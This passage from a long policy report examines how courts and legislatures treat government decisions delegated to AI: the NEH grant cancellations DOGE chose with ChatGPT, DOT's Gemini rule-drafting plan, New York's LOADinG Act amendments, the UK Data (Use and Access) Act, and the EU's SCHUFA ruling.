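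The ruling also does not open general spending policy to challenge. The plaintiffs had also challenged the closure of NEH programmes, staff cuts and the likely effect on future funding, but McMahon dismissed those claims early, partly for lack of standing. The remaining claims concerned individual decisions to cancel grants, which she could judge together because the officials had made them all in the same way. If DOGE had used ChatGPT to choose which NEH programmes would get no money the following year, the same plaintiffs would probably have had no case.

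### How the prompts became evidence

The government at first gave the court 27 documents and presented them as the complete record of the decision. They did not show which officials had selected the grants or how, and contained nothing about ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. She ordered the government to add to it and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. About 3,700 more documents followed. On 6 March 2026 the plaintiffs filed the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), seeking a decision without a trial.

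Discovery, which let the plaintiffs demand evidence, changed the outcome. In an earlier ruling, based on the limited evidence then available, McMahon had found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech but had not shown that they were likely to win on DOGE's lack of authority. The emails and sworn testimony later proved that DOGE lacked authority. The plaintiffs added their equal protection claims only after discovery, when they could cite the search terms and the ChatGPT rationales. Without discovery, they might have won only on free speech, and nobody would have had to explain the ChatGPT prompt.

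This evidence survived partly by luck. The opinion relies on Fox's spreadsheet, his testimony and facts the government admitted for the prompt and the answers, and it cites no ChatGPT logs. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the plaintiffs asked for sanctions over missing messages. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but refused sanctions, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. Her order does not require agencies to save their prompts. If an official kept only the final list, future plaintiffs would have much less evidence.

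### The remedy and its limits

Thirteen months after the letters, McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform every affected grantee. She also barred the government from using the cancellations as a basis for spending the money elsewhere, and from ending the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. The order covers all the grantees in the class as well as those who sued by name.

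The judgment does not require immediate payment, however, or decide whether the government owes anyone money under a grant agreement. To get an order for payment, a grantee may need to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the federal government. The delay had already harmed some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book on a temple theft and the antiquities trade, and says that the NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it. Her grant period would have ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment. An interim injunction in 2025 barred the government from committing the money elsewhere, but the cancellations were still in effect on the day of the ruling, according to the opinion.

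The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it was unclear immediately after the ruling whether the government planned to appeal. The status of any appeal remains uncertain. The rule on adopted AI output therefore has the authority of one trial court. It binds the parties to this case, but other judges can choose whether to follow it.

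## AI-drafted federal regulations in the United States

McMahon left open whether a chatbot's answer can be an adequate reason for a federal decision. The same question arises on a larger scale for regulations, which bind whole industries. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to use a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to draft regulations. DOT regulates air safety, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. Unlike most budget cuts, regulations must follow a procedure set by Congress, and the people they affect can often challenge them in court.

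### The Transportation Department's plan

More than 100 DOT employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter entered a few keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a regulation it proposes. A staff member recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing, which would leave mainly the preamble, where the agency explains itself. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", but judges look there for the agency's reasons.

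At a meeting in January, the Department of Transportation's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted proposals to go from idea to White House review in 30 days, although complex regulations can take months or years to write. According to the meeting notes, his standard was "good enough." An anonymous staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. There is strong evidence for the plan, but this account is the only evidence for that rule. Zerzan also called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, a claim one administration technology official attributed to marketing.

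DOT did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. In July 2026 its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said that AI was speeding up rulemaking and helping the department digest tens of thousands of public comments, according to Smith's *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (2026). The Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy, dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a "final DOT action document". The policy does not define that phrase, which may not cover a proposed rule. It also gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026", so it is unclear when the requirement began.

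Meanwhile, DOT has created more drafting work for itself. In April 2026 it issued *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures*, which assigns a task force to recommend rules for repeal. According to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*, DOT's agencies must also identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation. Officials generally have to write a new regulation to repeal an old one, which usually takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025). DOT has fewer people to do this work. Between President Trump's return to office and January 2026, it lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

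### DOGE's tool for repealing rules

DOGE, whose officials cancelled the humanities grants, had also proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, according to a presentation leaked to the *Washington Post* in July 2025. Software would draft the documents and lawyers would edit them. The tool, SweetREX, runs mainly on Gemini. A third-year economics undergraduate created it, according to *FAR from the APA* (2026), by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem in Notice & Comment.

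DOGE presented SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents about the tool that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom-of-information requests. SweetREX would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case" and required staff to write down their reasons if they disagreed. Officials with hundreds of recommendations to review would therefore have extra work only when they wanted to keep a regulation, even though the agency has to justify a repeal in court.

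It is uncertain how much SweetREX has achieved. Goodwin and Salem write that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations, and reportedly to write all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether HUD had written or rescinded any rules because of it, and HUD's public list of AI uses omits the tool. DOGE had also promised to cut the time needed to process 100,000 comments from an estimated 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks. The 36-hour estimate may therefore understate the time saved, but it also suggests that the tool's promoters did not know what the work involved.

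### Where AI could replace judgment

Suppose DOT wants railways to inspect the brakes on freight wagons every two years instead of every year. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) generally requires it to publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule with its reasons. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB, reviews significant drafts before publication. Zerzan's 30-day target refers to this White House review, so it covers only the first part of the process.

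The main judgment in the proposal is the choice of two years. If an official asks Gemini for a rule that "reduces the burden of brake inspections", the model may supply the figure without anyone at DOT comparing it with eighteen months. A court could reject such a rule because agencies must consider obvious alternatives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against a DOT agency that had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without considering whether to require airbags alone. The court also held that an agency must justify a repeal as it would a new regulation, so the duty also applies to repealing rules that SweetREX marks for deletion.

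During the comment period, AI could replace the official who reads public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool that classifies each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a proposal, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. DOT has a similar tool. But agencies must respond to significant comments, and a comment's significance depends on its argument, whichever side it takes. Sorting by position could group a brake engineer's technical objection with 30,000 copies of a form letter opposing the same rule.

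At the last stage, an official who chose the two-year period long before may ask Gemini to write the reasons for it. Courts do not accept contrived reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was a pretext. But that evidence included internal documents that were not in the agency's original record. A court that sees only a well-written preamble has no particular cause to suspect that the reasons came after the decision.

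### An invented study and an unanswered comment

Under *State Farm*, a regulation fails the APA's "arbitrary and capricious" test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. If a regulation requires inspections every two years, a judge checks whether the agency reasoned from the evidence to that interval, not whether it is the best one.

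Gemini's draft might cite a nonexistent study of 12,000 wagons that supposedly found no more brake failures under two-yearly inspections. A railway union might then point out in a comment that it can't find the study. If DOT still relied on the study to issue the rule, it would have no evidence for its central claim and should lose in court. The outcome would be less certain if the preamble also cited three genuine studies with the same finding, because the APA requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* favours using AI to find rules to repeal, but warns that a court could strike down an error-laden rule even over a minor mistake.

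Now suppose the study is real, but the engineer points out in a comment that it covered only flat routes and that brakes wear faster in the mountains. The tool files the comment under "opposes", and the final rule never mentions mountains. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court temporarily blocked an air-pollution rule after finding that the agency had probably failed to answer an important concern raised in the comments. DOT would risk the same result, whether an official or the software had missed the engineer's point.

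In both examples, the mistake is visible in the published text. If Gemini finds the engineer's comment and writes a persuasive answer, and no official reads either, the rule could survive arbitrary-and-capricious review, which tests the quality of the reasons much better than it tests whether an official held them. The review will therefore catch less de facto delegation as language models get better at writing preambles.

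Goodwin and Salem argue that a model trained on internet forums may have absorbed prejudices that no agency could lawfully rely on, and that an agency cannot rule this out if it cannot see how the model weighs its data. Their argument is strongest when an agency acts on a score or a keep-or-delete recommendation without working out its own reasons. It is weaker for a draft that an official has checked line by line, since courts do not usually investigate how a human drafter formed her opinions either.

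### Disclosure and the record

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed in 1946, does not mention AI. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that existing case law supports a duty of disclosure. Courts have required agencies to reveal the "critical factual material" behind a proposal and to explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they use. If Gemini estimated the number of brake failures, these requirements seem to apply. If it only turned an official's notes into paragraphs, its use was closer to that of a word processor, and Ascher accepts that current law may not cover every use. The Supreme Court also told lower courts in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) not to add their own procedures to the APA, so a general duty to label AI-written text would probably have to come from Congress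 or the president.

Ascher suggests that members of the public ask agencies about their use of AI in drafting rules. His group did so in a comment on a proposed federal employment rule, asking about the AI product, the prompts, the outputs and the checks that staff had made. An agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure, but it can refuse to disclose the information.

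Whether prompts belong in the record is also unsettled. Courts usually review a regulation only on the record, which is the material the agency considered. The record generally excludes internal drafts and deliberations, and an agency would argue that a prompt is part of drafting. A challenger could reply that a prompt used to produce an estimate or sort comments is part of the method behind the evidence. That reply seems stronger for prompts that sorted comments than for prompts that drafted prose.

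At DOT, the prompts may be deleted before anyone can make either argument. Under its AI policy, DOT automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first move any official records into a proper archive, so the policy does not permit them to destroy records, but someone has to recognise within a week that a prompt is a record. White House review alone can take up to 90 days, so an unsaved prompt would normally be deleted before the public saw the proposal.

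Courts also start from a "presumption of regularity", which means they assume officials have done their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that this made sense when agencies could be assumed to control the writing of their own rules. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected. A challenger therefore lacks the facts to overcome the presumption. The humanities grantees got their evidence after the government produced a visibly incomplete record, but a record with a full set of studies, comments and polished replies would give a judge much less reason to order discovery.

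### Whether delegation doctrine reaches software

The law on subdelegation, which covers agencies that pass on their power, is a closer fit for DOT's use of Gemini than the nondelegation doctrine, which does not govern that use because it applies to Congress. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies may normally delegate decisions to their own subordinates but need authority from Congress to delegate them to outsiders. Agencies may still take outside advice if they make the decision themselves.

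Because Gemini is neither a subordinate official nor an outside body, a court could treat it as a tool, as Albania's Constitutional Court treated Diella, and conclude that the official who signed the rule made the decision. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gives that view some support. The Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private company's financial projections to set a telecommunications levy because the company was subordinate to the commission, which kept the final say. DOT would argue that it has at least as much control over a Gemini draft as the commission had over those projections.

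Governing for Impact takes the opposite view on the law blog Notice & Comment. It argues that the APA and the cases on it can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement, which would bar an agency from handing a whole rulemaking to AI. *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about the fees that livestock dealers could charge, supports this argument. The Supreme Court held that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said that lawyers should not have questioned the official about how he reached his decision. American law may well forbid a secretary of transportation to sign a regulation that nobody has thought about, but a challenger would rarely get the chance to prove that this had happened.

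### What M-25-21 requires and who can enforce it

M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the safeguards for high-impact uses. An agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor performance, train the operators, provide human oversight, take feedback and offer affected individuals a human review and an appeal where appropriate. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

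M-25-21 lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis and parole, but the list does not include drafting regulations. The general definition might still cover the brake rule, because it includes decisions with a significant effect on human safety. If the two-year interval came from Gemini, its output was arguably a principal basis for the rule. DOT could answer that officials chose the interval and used Gemini only to write it up. Under M-25-21, human oversight does not by itself exempt a use from the high-impact label, although Homeland Security has relied on human review to avoid it. Even if the brake rule were labelled high-impact, the right of appeal would add little for a town beside a railway line, because it is much better suited to a person who has lost a benefit.

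Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. Three people who attended DOT's Gemini demonstration believed the presenter was the department's acting chief AI officer, who declined to comment to ProPublica. If they were right, the official who promoted the drafting tool could also have waived the safeguards for it.

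Outsiders cannot normally sue to enforce M-25-21 because it is an internal instruction, but OMB can demand reports and press an agency to comply. A challenger might use a missing impact assessment in an ordinary APA case as evidence that DOT ignored a known risk, though the court would still be applying the APA. The safeguards survived the last change of president, when OMB replaced the Biden administration's memorandum but kept its core requirements and waiver process, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

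OMB's memoranda also do not bind the companies that supply the models. Goodwin and Salem explain that agencies usually buy AI under purchasing rules for ordinary commercial products, which give the government much the same terms as any other customer. Those terms rarely include details of how a company trained its model. Goodwin and Salem recommend individually negotiated contracts for AI used in rulemaking, and acknowledge that these would take longer.

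### The case for careful use

Federal regulations are too extensive for any team of officials to reread regularly. Americans for Prosperity Foundation argues that AI is well suited to searching them for duplication and for rules that have strayed from their statutes. Agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise public comments, as another contributor to Notice & Comment observes, so sorting comments by machine extends the existing practice of delegating this work. AI lets agencies hand over more of it, and faster.

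Ascher, who wants disclosure, also sees legitimate uses for language models. His *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) compares them to junior staff, who can research, summarise and argue the other side if someone checks their work. He would rule out tasks where checking takes as long as doing the job from scratch. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to check that it is consistent with every relevant case. This distinction helps with the disagreement over SweetREX, because a lawyer can check a specific conflict that a model identifies between a regulation and a statute, but would have to redo the whole analysis to check a bare recommendation to delete the regulation.

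Comment-sorting is a borderline case. Ascher suggests that an agency could run its tool on a past rulemaking and compare the results with what its staff found at the time. He also wants reviewers to see the prompts, since a leading question tends to produce the answer the user wanted, and he would limit AI text to what staff have time to examine. That limit is hard to reconcile with DOT's plan, because a draft written in 20 minutes takes just as long to check as one that took months, and DOT has lost many of the people who could check it.

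The economist James Broughel doubts that more capacity will improve decisions at all. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications for what they would have done anyway. Arbitrary-and-capricious review could make this worse, since it rewards good justifications. But a model can also find the flaw in a proposal while officials are still willing to change it. In the brake example, DOT would gain most by asking Gemini for the best case against a two-year inspection interval before anyone had settled on it.

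## How New York and the United Kingdom rewrote their limits

Legislatures in New York and the United Kingdom both loosened their own statutory limits on government AI in 2025, even though a statute should last longer than an internal memorandum such as M-25-21, since a legislature has to vote to change it. New York repealed requirements for human review and impact assessments before any agency had to comply with them, restored some of them ten months later, and then repealed those too. The UK Parliament lifted its general restriction on decisions made without a person and now generally permits them, subject to safeguards.

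### New York's bill before it became law

New York's law began as something close to a ban. Its first version, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), barred state agencies from using algorithms to "aid or replace" human decisions in any function related to public services, unless a law specifically authorised it. This covered policy decisions as well as decisions about individuals, so an agency that wanted software to rank grant programmes for a budget cut would probably have needed the legislature's permission.

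By March 2024 the New York State Assembly's version had replaced the need for permission with a requirement for "meaningful human review". The final text, which the New York State Senate passed that June, required reviewers to understand the system's limitations, be trained in its use and have the authority to change its decisions. The review requirement covered functions related to public assistance benefits, and any others that materially affected an individual's rights, safety or welfare. A decision to cut childcare assistance across the state is arguably "related to" delivering that benefit, so even the narrower law might have applied to some policy decisions.

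Agencies also had to assess each system before using it and at least every two years afterwards. They had to publish each assessment, with some redactions allowed, and stop using any system whose assessment found discriminatory or biased results. The law named no regulator and set no penalty, so enforcement would probably have depended on someone going to court.

The sponsors added job protections only three days before both houses passed the bill, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. These barred agencies from using automated systems in ways that caused employees to lose their jobs, hours or pay, and from transferring employees' duties to such systems. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2024. In *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI*, Justin (2024) described it as a win for the labour movement.

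### Three rounds of amendment

The legislature then changed the law three times in 14 months. The table shows what each act did.

| Provision | Law of December 2024 | Amendment of February 2025 | Expansion of December 2025 | Amendment of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review as a condition of use | Imposed it | Repealed it | Did not restore it, but required reviewers to sign assessments | Repealed the signing rule |
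| Impact assessments | Required them of state agencies | Repealed them | Restored them for state and local bodies | Repealed them again |
| One-off report to the legislature on systems in use | Required it | Repealed it | Restored it for state and local bodies | Repealed it again |
| Public lists of AI tools | None | Created an inventory of state AI systems and lists of tools used in employment decisions | Added a second inventory and lists of all other decision-making tools | Repealed the additions, but asked local bodies to list employment tools "to the extent feasible" |
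| Ban on displacing staff or transferring their present duties | Covered state employees | Kept it | Extended it to schools and public universities | Extended it to counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts |
| Ban on transferring future duties | Imposed it | Repealed it | Did not restore it | Did not restore it |

The 2024 law gave agencies a year before human review and assessments became compulsory. Hochul signed the repeal on 14 February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. That was ten months before the requirements were due to become compulsory. The expansion act also delayed its assessments by a year, and the repeal came after about two months.

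Both repeals came through a "chapter amendment", a bill that revises a law the governor has just signed. Governor Hochul and legislative leaders had agreed on the terms privately before she signed. The Manhattan Institute estimates that Hochul has amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate. In the memorandum for the first chapter amendment, the sponsor described some of the original provisions as unnecessarily burdensome. The public record doesn't show who asked for their removal.

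Even NYSUT, the state teachers' union, which lobbied on the law, seems to have lost track of its contents. In its case for the expansion act, the union wrote that the February amendment had required continued human review of automated systems (NYSUT, 2025), but the amendment's text strikes out that requirement (New York State Senate, 2025).

### Checking the Manhattan Institute's account

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the job protections, but the statutes support its central claim that the legislature repeatedly removed general rules on AI while extending the protections for public employees. The 2023 bill was stricter than the institute suggests, because the institute's summary describes a ban on some uses without human review but omits the bill's requirement for legal authorisation. The institute also lists community colleges among the employers that the 2026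 amendment added, although the expansion act already covered them.

In both rounds, the duty to report to the legislature took effect as soon as Hochul signed. Agencies had a year to file, and the legislature repealed the duty each time before the year was up. The institute describes the repealed rules as having delayed start dates, which is true of human review and assessments but not of the reporting duty.

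The job protections also grew less tidily than the institute suggests. The expansion act, as printed by the New York State Senate, added clauses to the law on school districts but copied a phrase that barred only the transfer of duties performed by "employees of the state or any agency or public authority". Read literally, the act still allowed a school district to give a teacher's duties to an AI system if nobody lost a job, hours or pay. The 2026 amendment, which the New York State Assembly (2026) printed as a companion bill, replaced the phrase with "school district". The amendment's final version, from the New York State Senate, extends the ban to nearly every public employer in the state.

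### Do the job protections limit AI or protect jobs?

The ban on transferring duties applies even when nobody loses work or pay. The Manhattan Institute objects that this stops an agency from letting software take over tasks gradually as staff retire. The law does not define "displacement", and the institute expects cautious managers to avoid any use that might prompt a union complaint. Taxpayers would get slower and more expensive services, but each would lose too little to organise against it.

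But the institute's best evidence on productivity comes from people who use AI to do their existing jobs faster. One study found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support staff by 14%, and in a British trial civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. New York's law doesn't clearly forbid this kind of use. Its ban covers only AI systems that control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" activities affecting the public's safety, welfare or rights. The institute accepts that a drafting assistant might fall outside that definition, though it doubts that agency lawyers would take the risk. The harm to public services is still a prediction, because the institute found no formal dispute under the act, though it notes that such complaints often stay private until they are decided.

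The unions gave reasons beyond jobs. The NYS AFL-CIO's *LOADinG Act will ensure state uses AI responsibly* argued for the 2024 bill because automated systems already affect matters from food benefits to taxes and can be biased or insecure. It presented human oversight, assessments and the role of trained workers as parts of one safeguard. NYSUT wanted to stop AI from becoming the sole decision-maker for vital services. CSEA, the civil service union, was more direct about jobs. Its *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025) describes the expansion as protection against layoffs and cuts in hours or salary.

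Both sides have a point, because a rule about who does the work can also keep decisions with people. If caseworkers now decide who gets childcare assistance, the state cannot give that duty to software. The same might apply to analysts who work out spending cuts, but only if the software's output would meaningfully influence the public's welfare. The job protections therefore limit AI in policy indirectly, though their drafters probably didn't have that in mind.

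These job protections are a poor substitute for human review, however. A caseworker who approves every AI recommendation unread has kept her duties, so letting the AI decide in practice may not break the rule. The rule also gives no explanation or appeal to a parent whose claim she refuses. And since the legislature dropped the ban on transferring future duties, an agency could give a newly created task to software from the first day.

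### What the United Kingdom now permits

Until 2026, UK law gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, a rule it inherited from the European Union. Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces the old rule, Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). A decision was significant if it had legal effects or affected the person to a similar degree. The right did not apply to decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by domestic law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

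Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced that article. Suppose a council wants software to decide who gets a hardship payment based on applicants' income and rent. Under the old rule, it had to meet one of the exceptions or have an official take part in the decision. Under the new rule, it can let the software decide if it tells applicants about the decision and allows them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So a person might look at the case only after the software has refused it, and only if the applicant asks.

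The stricter rule still applies to "special category" data, which include health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Software may make a significant decision from such data only with explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The council would have to meet that test if it also used applicants' medical records. Many decisions on disability benefits should also fall under the rule because they use health data.

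The new law is clearer than the old one about what counts as a solely automated decision. It defines this as a decision with no "meaningful human involvement", so an official's token signature should not be enough to avoid the safeguards. But ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful, and these could require a real examination of each case or accept something much weaker.

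Parliament already accepted a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their rules on automated decisions do not apply if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process would apparently pass that test even if the officer never used the opportunity. The police have a separate exemption that lets them omit the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security or preventing crime, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

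None of these rules covers general policy. The old and new versions both concern decisions about an identifiable person, so a minister could let an AI system set the national budget for hardship payments without triggering either. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the new safeguards also do not cover AI-assisted decisions about individuals if a person was meaningfully involved, even where the AI strongly influenced the result. Huq looks instead to the *Tameside* duty, an older rule of English judicial review that requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information. That duty can also apply to policy decisions.

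### The case for the change, and against it

According to Solicitors Journal's *Exploring the Data Use and Access Act*, the government said the Act as a whole would simplify the rules for organisations and encourage innovation while keeping data protection standards high. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, broadly supported it. On 31 March 2026 his office opened a consultation on guidance for the new rules. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the rules as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

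Businesses had lobbied on automated decisions for some time, but Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* suggests that many had not realised such decisions were already legal in some circumstances with human oversight. If so, clearer guidance might have met part of the demand without changing the law.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the committee of MPs examining the bill that the clause removed people's right to meaningful human involvement in significant decisions, except those using special category data. This was accurate, although the right had always had exceptions. The charity also feared that Parliament would miss the chance to improve the safeguards for automated decisions. Parliament passed the change, and the debate continued in another committee.

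### The Joint Committee's proposals

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that existing law left people exposed to harm from AI without reliable redress. It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, and made 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). High-risk systems would need approval before deployment, and some uses would be illegal. It would also be illegal to develop systems so powerful that they risk widespread, serious harm, including by evading human control.

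The regulator could test systems, order their withdrawal and provide remedies without forcing people into expensive litigation. Organisations would have to disclose and explain their use of any AI with significant effects on "individuals, groups and communities". Because this duty includes effects on groups, it could cover some policy decisions, which UK data protection law does not.

Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that the committee wants ministers to strengthen the rules on automated decisions using their existing powers, which would not require a new Act. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), states that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office was less worried about the existing framework, telling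 the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a dedicated bill when the committee reported. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, say the government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November 2026. Three days after that date they still described it as expected, and it remains unclear whether the government has replied.

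### States that added rules

Several US states have moved in the opposite direction. A 2024 Maryland law requires state agencies to list their high-risk AI systems and assess their impact. In 2025 Kentucky required agencies to disclose AI used in decisions about people and businesses, and Texas set standards for government systems that play a large part in important decisions. Montana went furthest on human review, requiring a responsible official to review AI recommendations that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges. These laws mainly address individual decisions, and a later legislature could amend them, as New York's did.

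### Who kept their protections

Public employees gained most from New York's changes. Their unions worked on the law through successive rounds of revision, and the surviving provisions gave their members specific protections to defend. The Manhattan Institute reports that NYSUT and the union for City University staff helped draft the 2025 amendments. The unions can also take complaints to the state's Public Employment Relations Board.

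State agencies also gained, because they no longer had to arrange human review or publish assessments. People whose benefits or rights depend on automated systems lost out. Unions had argued for human review on their behalf, and there is no evidence in the record that the unions traded it for job protections. But no group preserved the requirement until it took effect. Claimants who have never had a review, and may not know that software handled their cases, are unlikely to campaign against the requirement's repeal.

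The old British right had been in force for years, so delay cannot explain the change. It removed the general restriction on automated decisions based on ordinary personal data, which gave companies and public bodies more freedom to automate and left the people affected without that protection. The Public Law Project, a charity, defended the restriction in Parliament but failed to save it. The stricter rule for special category data survived, but it was already in the bill when the charity gave evidence, so the charity's objections at that stage do not explain the exception.

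An ordinary statute can bind an agency without binding the legislature that passed it, which also lets lawmakers correct a rule that proves unworkable. New York's sponsor claimed that parts of the original law were too burdensome, but the legislature repealed those parts before anyone could test the claim. The unions' protection is also temporary, because the ban in the Civil Service Law expires on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews it.

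## European law on automated government decisions

No parliament in the European Union can repeal an EU regulation on its own, so limits in EU law are harder for one government to undo than New York's were. The two most important regulations are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and restricts automated decisions about individuals, and the AI Act of 2024, which imposes duties on organisations that build or use risky AI systems, including public authorities. Courts in France and the Netherlands have drawn further limits from the French constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Like most law on automated decisions, these rules mainly cover individual decisions.

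### The ban in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the UK inherited and has since replaced, still applies in the EU. It bans solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and legal authorisation. A welfare agency will usually need the legal authorisation exception, which requires an EU or national law that permits the automated decision and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

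The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which can be breached even if the person affected never invokes the right. This is useful because people seldom know they have grounds to complain. France's Defender of Rights (2025), a public ombudsman, received few complaints about algorithms even though agencies were automating more and more individual decisions in part or in full. Complainants cared mostly about the outcome and could not see the process that produced it.

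The article has two large gaps for government decisions. It protects only natural persons, so a clinic that loses its grant has no rights under it. The word "solely" also seems to let an agency avoid the ban by having an official sign each decision.

### When a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the private German credit agency involved, narrowed the second gap. In this case, the court interpreted Article 22 for the first time, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked to see her data and have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

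The court disagreed. The German judges who referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not explain the scoring because it did not know how it worked.

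This reasoning matters for de facto delegation. Suppose a city's housing office uses software to score applicants for fraud risk, and its officials refuse 98% of those it marks as high-risk. If the SCHUFA reasoning applies, the score is the decision, and the officials' signatures don't take it outside Article 22. The office would then need a law that authorises automated refusals and provides the safeguards. Kupor's test for US federal hiring depends on where the official's reasons came from, which is hard to prove. A court applying SCHUFA can instead look at how regularly refusals follow high scores, which the office's records should show.

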